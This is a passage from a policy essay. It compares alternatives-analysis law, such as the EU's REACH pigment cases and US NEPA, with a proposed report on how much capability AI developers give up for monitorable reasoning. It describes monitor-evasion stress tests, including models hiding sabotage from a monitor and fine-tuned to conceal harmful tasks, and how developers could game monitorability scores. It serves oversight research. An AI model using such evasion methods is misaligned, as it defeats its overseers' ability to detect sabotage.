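Sweden, which had voted against the approval, took the Commission to court. The EU's General Court annulled the approval in March 2019 in *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16). It ruled that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, and that the Commission must refuse permission if the evidence leaves this uncertain. The environmental law group ClientEarth concludes in *The European Court annulled an authorisation* that neither the Commission nor anyone else has to prove that a substitute exists, and that an applicant cannot leave doubts to be resolved in a later review.

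The Commission appealed, arguing that this standard was impossible to meet because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the appeal in *Commission v Sweden* (2021), but said that applicants don't need absolute certainty. Once the Commission has examined enough reliable information in detail, it may approve a use if the remaining doubt is negligible. It had not done this for the pigments, and its decision showed that it was still unsure.

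The Court of Justice kept the 2016 approval in force until the Commission made a new decision. Annulling the approval at once would have made the company's original application pending again, so the company could have kept selling the pigments without the approval's limits, which included annual caps of 2,100 tonnes on the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes on the red. The ruling also corrected the General Court, which had thought that immediate annulment would stop sales.

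In March 2022, the European Commission refused permission for the four remaining uses. Permission for the other two had lapsed in 2019 because the company had not applied to renew it. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) relies on submissions from rival paint producers and their customers, and on the experience of countries that had stopped using the pigments decades earlier. Most of this evidence had been available in 2016. The Commission reached the opposite result mainly because it now counted the unresolved doubt against the applicant.

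The evidence from rivals deserves some caution, because a company that sells a substitute profits when regulators ban the original. But rivals also know what customers will accept, and the applicant had a chance to answer them. The Commission found that the applicant had not properly explained the conflicting evidence.

### How much worse a substitute may be

An applicant can make every substitute fail by defining the required performance narrowly enough. Suppose a manufacturer needs yellow paint for a roadside warning sign. Several pigments may qualify if drivers only need to see the sign clearly for ten years, but perhaps none will if the paint must match the exact shade, opacity and heat resistance of lead chromate, even though the sign never gets hot enough for heat resistance to matter.

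The 2016 decision came close to the narrow version. It allowed the pigments wherever a product's performance in colour, opacity, durability or heat stability was "technically achievable only by using that substance" and was necessary for the intended use. The Commission presented this condition as a real limit on its approval. The Court of Justice held that the condition only repeated what the law already required, so nobody could tell which uses it allowed.

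A newer approval raises a similar question. In a notice from the European Commission (2026), one approved use of chromium trioxide is to create a durable "chromium decorative surface" on plastic car parts. A coating of another metal might look as good and last as long, but it would not be a chromium surface. The notice states in a single clause that there are no alternatives, though the full decision is longer.

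On appeal, the Commission also defended a rule that a substitute must perform at least as well as the original. It accepted that substitutes for the lead pigments were on the market, but said that they did not perform as well and that it had discretion to allow no loss of performance. The judges answered that a decision based on such a rule would be unlawful. REACH is meant to replace dangerous substances, and refusing any loss of performance would often prevent that.

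This rules out the position of the American lenders who would not give up any accuracy for a fairer model, but the judges did not set a figure for how much loss a company must accept. The Commission's 2022 test also sets no figure, but it is more specific. If a substitute performs somewhat worse, the applicant normally has to show that neither it nor its customers could cope by making a reasonable additional effort.

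Suppose a substitute paint needs two coats where lead chromate needs one, and the second coat adds 4% to the cost of repainting a crane. The crane's owner could probably absorb this. If the substitute breaks down in the oven where a factory bakes paint onto metal panels, extra work might not fix the problem, and the factory would have a much better case for continuing to use lead chromate. The loss of performance matters because of what customers would have to do about it, so an applicant cannot rely on a lower laboratory score alone.

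The Commission never measured how much worse the substitute pigments were. Once it found that the company had failed to prove its case on alternatives, it did not have to weigh the pigments' benefits against their risks. The burden of proof decided the outcome, as it did in *Holt*, the prison-beard case.

### Few refusals and long delays

Refusals have been rare. When the General Court ruled in March 2019, EEB counted 185 authorisations and accused the Commission of approving every request. However, *Key REACH authorization judgments offer lessons*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, dates the first refusal to February 2019. By March 2026, the Commission's list of decisions included several refused or withdrawn applications, according to the regulatory news service CDX. The Commission also sometimes approves only part of what a company requested.

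A high approval rate does not by itself show that the Commission is lenient. Companies that can easily switch have little reason to apply, so those that do should be the ones with the hardest substitution problems. In IPEN's *EU court closes door*, Frida Hök of ChemSec, a Swedish organisation that campaigns for safer chemicals, rejects this reasoning, saying that regulators had been "extremely permissive" because they assumed that a company would not apply if it had an alternative. The pigment case supports Hök's objection, because the manufacturer applied even though its competitors were already selling substitutes.

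Delay is a bigger weakness. In June 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* reported that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, although the legal limit is three months. Discussions with member states then added months or years. A company that applies on time can continue until the decision is made, so it can benefit greatly from a slow one. DCC could sell the pigments for nearly seven years after their sunset date, although the Commission eventually found that DCC had never proved its case.

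The same rule benefits companies that submit poor applications. The Ombudsman, who inspected the files of 12 applications, could not rule out that some companies deliberately submitted incomplete ones to gain time. In their first check, the committees looked only at whether "all the boxes have been ticked". The Ombudsman wanted the Commission to reject inadequate applications quickly, which would end the company's right to continue using the substance.

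The Commission blamed the delays on an unexpectedly large number of applications, disagreements among member states and the work of applying the new court rulings. It added that companies might sue if it refused more applications, because the expert committees had supported almost all of them. This concern has some basis, since under EU case law the Commission needs strong contrary evidence to depart from a committee's opinion. But the Commission also said that it "no longer" tries to repair applications with serious shortcomings, which suggests that it used to. The Ombudsman upheld the finding of maladministration.

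Even a successful court challenge may not stop a company from using a substance. In April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled another approval, for chromium trioxide, in a case brought by the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*). The judges gave the Commission a year to make a new decision. It missed the deadline, so the application became pending again. CDX reports that the Commission has since extended many authorisations for chromium substances to July 2030.

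### Whether listing leads companies to switch

Counting approvals also misses companies that gave up a substance without applying, and the law may have its greatest effect on them. Having to apply makes the substance more expensive and its future less certain, so some companies will switch before the sunset date. Anne-Marie Vass, quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), said that companies should profit from being first to replace dangerous substances. They are unlikely to profit if regulators keep approving their rivals' older products.

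The pigment case gives only weak evidence that listing caused companies to switch. DCC let its permission lapse for road markings and some professional painting instead of asking for more time. That fits the explanation, but DCC may have had other reasons. Most of the switching described in the case happened long before the EU listed the pigments, and in at least one country a national ban on their use in road markings came first.

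### REACH in 2026

The Commission now regards the authorisation system as too burdensome, especially for substances with many uses. It has become more cautious about adding substances to the list and sees restrictions as simpler, because they apply to everyone without individual applications. In May 2025 Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said the planned reform of REACH would mean "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe.

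That reform did not happen. The Commission first announced the revision in 2020 and postponed it several times, and an internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. Roswall said reopening the law would "not be helpful" when industry needed certainty, as quoted in Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026). Germany's chemical industry association welcomed the decision.

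The Commission still plans to simplify REACH by amending its technical annexes, which it can do without Parliament's full legislative procedure. It does not appear to be considering changes to the authorisation procedure itself. In November 2026, ministers approved a simplification law that covers the labelling of chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). Companies that want to keep using a listed substance therefore still have to file an analysis of alternatives, though the Commission may add fewer substances to the list.

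### Environmental impact statements in the United States

American federal agencies must also compare alternatives, but they don't have to choose the least harmful one. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency planning a major project with significant environmental effects must publish an environmental impact statement that compares the project with reasonable alternatives and with doing nothing. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to make informed decisions but doesn't require wise ones, so an agency can build a road on the more damaging route once it has properly studied the better one. Two changes in 2025 weakened outside checks on that study. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had set common standards for these statements since 1978, leaving agencies to rely largely on their own procedures. In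 May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects. The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include and which alternatives are feasible. An agency that analyzes a less harmful route only briefly is now more likely to win in court.

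## What the cases show about baselines and verification

The cases differ on who must make the comparison, what counts as the alternative, how much worse that alternative may be, and who checks the comparison.

| Case | Who must show what | Baseline | Tolerance | Who checks | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's reporting duty (proposed) | The owner of a black box reports how accurate interpretable models are | Interpretable models on the same task | None set; readers decide | Critics who can get the data | A company can tune the interpretable model carelessly and withhold the data |
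| GPT-6 Astra | Nobody had to compare architectures | OpenAI's older models | A limit OpenAI has not stated | OpenAI, with some tests by the AI Security Institute | OpenAI published nothing on an Astra without recurrent depth |
| US lending | A plaintiff produces a fairer model that serves the lender as well | Other versions of the lender's model | Disputed, from no loss to 1–2% of performance | Courts, bank examiners and, at Upstart, a monitor | Upstart and its monitor never agreed on a tolerance |
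| US constitutional law | The government shows that no gentler measure would achieve its aim | Measures available or in use elsewhere | None; the alternative must work as well | Courts | Judges seldom had measurements, and some went out of date |
| British safety law | An employer shows that a further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth | Recognised good practice | Costs up to about 10 times the benefit | Inspectors and courts | Some safety cases became a formality |
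| EU chemicals law | A company shows that no suitable alternative exists | Substitutes available in the EU | Some loss, if users could cope with reasonable effort | Expert committees, the Commission and member states | Delay kept two pigments on sale for nearly seven years past their sunset date |

Few of these disputes depended on a precise figure. The prison-beard and pigment cases were decided on the burden of proof. The most careful measurements came from Upstart, where an outsider could build and test other versions of the model, but the two sides still disagreed at the end because nobody had set a tolerance in advance. A rule for AI developers should therefore set the baseline and name the checker before anyone knows the result. It should also set the tolerance if lawmakers want the figure to influence which design a developer chooses.

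### Four possible baselines

In an invented example, a developer's new model uses recurrent depth and scores 75% on a set of software tasks. The developer must report how a version with a standard architecture would have scored, and it could use any of four baselines.

| Baseline | Score | Apparent loss | What the comparison hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 60% | 15 points | A year of better data, training and computing |
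| A rival's readable model | 73% | 2 points | The rival's budget, data and tuning |
| A same-generation model at equal computing | 71% | 4 points | How hard the developer worked on each design |
| Small pairs of models, extrapolated upward | 70–74% | 1–5 points | Whether the trend continues at full size |

The previous model is the easiest baseline because the developer already has its scores, and OpenAI used it for Astra. It is also the most misleading baseline, because a standard version of Astra would have shared most of the 15-point gain and some of the loss in monitorability. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the design changed both.

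Anyone can test a rival's model without the developer's help. If a rival sells a readable model that scores 73%, the developer can hardly claim that readable models can't score above 60%. But the two companies differ in too many ways for the gap between their models' scores to measure the effect of architecture.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got different estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving depending on whose models it included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier one when METR used only Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times when it included every developer's. According to METR, the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either would distort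 a comparison between a developer and its rival. Other defensible choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a developer that could choose the analysis after seeing the results could greatly influence the figure it reported.

The fairest baseline is a same-generation model built with equal computing, but "equal computing" needs a definition because developers can shrink their counts by leaving out parts of a project, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) explain in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. DeepSeek, for example, put the direct development costs of its V3 model at under $6 million, which excluded the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions.

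Suppose the final run for each architecture used 100 units of computing, but the developer spent another 40 on failed attempts to make recurrence work. At 100 units each, the recurrent version scores 75% and the standard version 71%. With 140 units, the standard version might have scored 73%, which would halve the gap. The first comparison is more useful for decisions about later models, since the developer won't have to repeat its failures. The second more fully reflects the computing used to build this model, and a report could give both.

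Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society from their compute totals, so that a law based on compute thresholds doesn't discourage that work. A capability-cost report should not allow this exemption, because the report would then omit the extra monitoring that a less readable model may need.

### Ways to tilt the comparison

Giving two designs the same amount of computing doesn't guarantee that the developer tunes them equally well. Suppose two designs are equally good, and each one's scores across different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 50 trials will be about 2.2 points above the design's mean, and the best of 5 about 1.2 points. A developer that tried 50 settings for the reference design and 5 for the alternative would, on average, report a loss of about one point due entirely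 to the extra trials.

Giving each design the same number of trials removes that error but may introduce a smaller one in the other direction. Researchers have been refining the standard Transformer for years, so a new recurrent design could need more trials to reach its best performance. It makes sense for developers to report the trials, computing and staff time that each design received, so that readers can allow for the difference.

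A developer could also run twenty tests and publish only five. If the alternative loses two points on average across all twenty, with losses ranging from zero to eight, the five largest could average six. Combining the tests into one index helps only if the developer doesn't choose which tests go in. It is simpler to name the tests before training starts and publish every result.

The monitorability figures are just as easy to distort. Redwood Research sketches stress tests in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor catching it. In the mildest version, testers only tell the model to avoid detection. They can next improve the instruction, then fine-tune the model to hide better. A developer that used the mildest version on its chosen model and a harsher one on the alternative could conceal a large gain in monitorability. Both designs therefore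 need the same preparation, monitor and false-alarm rate.

### Extrapolating from small models

No developer will train two leading models just for a report, so the reported capability gap for a full-size alternative will usually be a forecast. In another invented example, a developer trains pairs of models with 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the computing planned for its main run. The standard versions are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points behind the recurrent ones. The gap grows by half a point with each tenfold increase in computing, and the main run uses 100 times as much as the largest pair, or two more tenfold increases, so the developer forecasts a gap of 3 points.

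Small errors in the measurements become large ones in the forecast. Number the pairs 0, 1 and 2, counting tenfold steps, which puts the main run at 4. If chance gives each measured gap a standard error of 0.5 points, the variance of a straight-line forecast is

0.5² × (1/3 + (4 − 1)²/2).

The 1 inside the brackets is the average position of the three pairs, and the final 2 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The standard error is the square root of the result, about 1.1 points, so the 95% range is 0.8 to 5.2 points. Training each pair four times would narrow the range to 1.9–4.1 points.

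Repeating the small runs can't show whether the straight-line trend continues at larger sizes. Recurrence might help only above a certain size, or its advantage might level off. A pair at a tenth of full size would test the trend much better, but would use 20% as much computing as the main run, compared with about 2% for the three small pairs, or 9% with four repeats.

A forecast can also go wrong over time. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests that a new architecture might make no immediate difference to how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought (CoT), yet make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next. In an invented example, both architectures begin with a no-CoT time horizon of 4 minutes, which doubles each generation for the standard architecture and triples for the recurrent one. Two generations later, the horizons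 are 16 and 36 minutes. A comparison at the start would show no difference, and by the time the difference was obvious, the developer might have built too much around the recurrent architecture to give it up. The developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison with each generation.

### Reporting before the main run

The same contributor expects arguments about architecture to be hardest to win once a model exists, because people have worked hard on it and have strong reasons to release it. Removing the architecture would mean paying for another training run, and the developer would be tempted by a half measure, such as a little fine-tuning to make the reasoning more readable. Another participant replied that keeping a technique out of the next model, once there is clear evidence that it does harm, is easier than blocking it without evidence.

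Small pairs could supply some of that evidence in time. A developer could file a first report before its main run, using results from the small pairs, and a second at release with results for the finished model. Readers could then check the first report's forecasts against the second. If the developer had used the small models to forecast a score of 75% for the recurrent version and it scored 74%, readers would have some reason to trust the forecast for the version that nobody built, but much less if it scored 85%.

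Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason not to wait for the finished model. Apollo, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because it happened much earlier in development.

### What an outsider could check

A checker could use computing records to verify the comparison without repeating all of it. These records list which runs took place, when, and how large they were, so they would show if a developer had run ten times as many trials of one design as of the other. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that auditors can examine, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. They also favour tracking spending as well as computing, since each can reveal errors in the other. A developer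 that buys services from another company may not know how much computing they used, but it will know how much it paid for them.

Records show less about whether engineers chose sensible settings for the alternative or gave up on it early, so a checker has to ask staff. Redwood Research thinks staff interviews, combined with a way for employees to report problems directly to the evaluator, could be enough to verify opaque serial depth without showing anyone the architecture. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews during eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed data on computing, headcount and AI use. For an earlier review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews. Combining these sources is sensible because an employee may be reluctant to embarrass an employer but willing to mention which document to request.

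The most direct check is to retrain some of the smallest pairs. The evaluator would choose which ones, so the developer could not prepare only the favourable cases, and each run would use 1/10,000 of the main run's computing. The retraining would have to happen on the developer's own machines because the data and code are secret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Small repeats would catch invented or selected results, but they couldn't confirm the forecast for the full-size model.

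Finally, a checker can compare the published report with the internal results behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August report on AI-assisted research. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer could likewise describe a capability cost in a way that is accurate but misleading.

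### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have been working inside the companies they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and it named computing and training information as commercially sensitive. A capability-cost report would draw on exactly that information, so this kind of access is well suited to checking one.

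Publishing the results is harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

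METR had worked under different terms only weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis under the October arrangement. More of the evaluators' text was redacted under that arrangement even though they had more rights, probably because they now had something worth redacting. Anyone checking a developer's report of capability costs should also expect more redactions when given more rights.

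OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, which is close to the monitorability half of the report. None of the four assessors is assigned to compare architectures. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and intermediate versions of models where an evaluation needs them, so a comparison would not require an entirely new kind of access.

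The terms on publication would cause more trouble:

- Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the group may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
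- OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Transluce's restriction would defeat the purpose of a public capability-cost report, because a rejected alternative is almost always an internal model. The public could learn how monitorable the released model was but nothing about the rejected one. A law requiring the comparison would have to override such restrictions, at least for the main figures.

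Some critics think assessors have too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Internal messages could matter a good deal for a capability-cost report, because an engineer's remark that nobody had tuned the standard version would be more informative than a page of scores.

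Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR took no payment for the October assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The point about authority is the most serious here, because an invited evaluator can verify an existing comparison but cannot make a company train the model needed to complete one. Upstart rejected its monitor's most important recommendation even though that monitor could build alternatives itself.

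Evaluators could do more to make companies' figures comparable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator that used the same method for several developers would avoid the inconsistent tests that Davies and Bearman found in companies' own disclosures.

### Advertising the technique to rivals

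A developer that reports that a standard architecture would need three times as much computing also tells other developers that its new architecture is worth copying. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies take this danger seriously. They may have a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since a published figure could persuade cautious developers to abandon readable reasoning.

Rivals may already know the secret, which partly answers the objection. The press reported Astra's recurrent depth before the model's release, and rivals could check its price and test its performance. But they had no estimate of how much the technique had contributed, which is the most useful fact for a company deciding whether to copy it. So the objection still has force, and it gets stronger as the reported gain grows.

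Confidential filing would address most of the concern about disclosure. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers send details of architecture, computing and training only to government, and share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that these two kinds of information overlap. A capability-cost report contains both, but they are fairly easy to separate. The developer could publish how monitorable each design is and file the exact capability cost confidentially with a regulator.

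A confidential government file on which architectures work best would be an attractive target for spies, and Kolt and colleagues warn that an agency may be unable to protect or understand what it receives. They suggest penalties for misreporting, auditors approved by regulators, and protection for companies from liability that arises from taking part. That protection would need narrow limits here, because an injured person might need the same figures to prove that a safer design was practical.

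In the meantime, a developer could publish a range, stating that the computing factor was below 1.1, between 1.1 and 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, or above 3. Readers could then tell a trivial sacrifice from a serious one, while rivals would learn much less than from an exact figure such as 1.32. Rivals could still learn from a report in the top range that the less overseeable design offers a large gain. The regulator could delay publication for gains that large, though this would also delay public debate about the designs that most need it.

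Another advantage of filing is that a regulator with the exact figure could notice if a developer gave the regulator and its rivals different accounts of what it gained from an opaque design. The developer has a reason to exaggerate the gain when justifying the design to the regulator, and a reason to understate it to rivals.

### Scores as targets, and the expense

If regulators reward a high monitorability score, developers will train for the score. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson on this: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." A model could learn to write reasoning that satisfies one particular monitor, and would then look more overseeable without being easier to oversee. In the discussion of a neuralese ban, a contributor says that monitorability tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to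 look for, while people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice things nobody thought to test.

The contributor proposes that developers disclose their scores without having to reach a passing mark, and that a third party vouch for the methods and the unredacted results. Because less would depend on any one score, developers could report a wider range of tests, including experimental ones too unreliable to serve as a legal limit. Evaluators could also keep some tests secret. Redwood Research suggests auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden fault and see whether auditors can find and explain it from the model's reasoning. A developer would find it harder to train for a game whose hidden fault changes each time. These measures would not entirely remove the pressure to score well, particularly if a regulator uses the reports to decide what a company may release.

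If a main run costs $500 million, the three small pairs in the earlier example would cost about $11 million, or $44 million with four repeats. A developer that already trains small versions of its preferred architecture would spend only about half of that extra, to train the alternative. These sums are modest for a company planning a run of that size. Requiring a full-size alternative would double the cost of the main run, and an objection to the expense would then be justified.

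Size thresholds can spare smaller developers from reporting. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for money and computing, because a company could stay under either one alone. Data written by people is expensive but needs little computing, while machine-generated data is the opposite. They also recommend that regulators update the thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Redwood's definition of a near-frontier model needs fewer updates because it is relative to the best public models. A rule could also exempt routine improvements by requiring a report only when a design change raises opaque serial depth or no-CoT capability by more than a set amount.

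### Lending respectability to the choice

A developer could treat the report as permission to carry on as before. It could announce that a readable version of its model would have needed 40% more computing, then present the opaque model as the result of careful deliberation. American agencies may do much the same after an environmental impact statement. A precise number can also draw attention away from the risk, which nobody can measure nearly as well.

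However, a developer can choose the less overseeable design without publishing a figure. OpenAI released Astra without one, and critics had to argue about an architecture whose benefits they could not estimate. With a figure, they could at least reply that better oversight was worth a 40% loss of capability. The objection is still a good reason to make the developer write down, before it sees the results, how much capability it would give up for a stated gain in monitorability. If it then rejected an alternative within its own limit, it would have to explain why.

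The wording of the checker's verdict matters too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. A checker would then confirm that a measurement was sound without endorsing the decision that followed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The checker should also judge what the developer left out, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 after reading the unredacted version.

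### A specimen report

The report below is for an imaginary model, and every figure in it is invented. The capability figures continue the example of the three small pairs, each trained four times.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference design | General-purpose model with recurrent depth |
| Alternative design | Same model with a standard architecture and a readable CoT |
| Date | Filed before the main run; update due at release |
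| Baseline | Same generation, data and training computing; pairs at 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the main run |
| Capability cost at full size (forecast) | 1.9 to 4.1 points on software tasks, or 1.2 to 1.6 times the computing, assuming that each doubling adds 6 points |
| Monitorability gained (largest pair) | Monitor caught 82% of 400 planted sabotage attempts by the alternative and 61% by the reference design, a gain of 15 to 27 points; false alarms 1% for both |
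| Tests | Twelve, named before training; all results attached |
| Effort on reference design | 60 tuning trials; 2,400 staff hours |
| Effort on alternative design | 60 tuning trials; 900 staff hours |
| Computing used for the comparison | About 10% of the main run, including tuning |
| Limit stated in advance | Developer would accept 1.4 times the computing for a gain of at least 15 points |
| Not tested | Tasks lasting more than four hours; pairs above 1/100 of full size |
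| Checker's statement | The checker examined records of all 144 runs, interviewed 11 employees and repeated two of the smallest pairs. The results are accurate for the sizes tested. The alternative received less than half as much staff time, so its capability cost may be overstated. The developer redacted details of the architecture, which did not affect these findings. The checker could not confirm the forecast for full size and takes no position on which design the developer should use. |

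The developer's limit of 1.4 falls inside the forecast range of 1.2 to 1.6, so the report alone isn't enough to decide whether the developer should build the readable design. A regulator could ask for a larger pair to narrow the range. If doubt remained, the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof. A rule modeled on EU chemicals law would require the developer to use the readable design unless it could show that the true factor was above 1.4, while one modeled on American lending law would require a critic to show that the factor was below 1.4.
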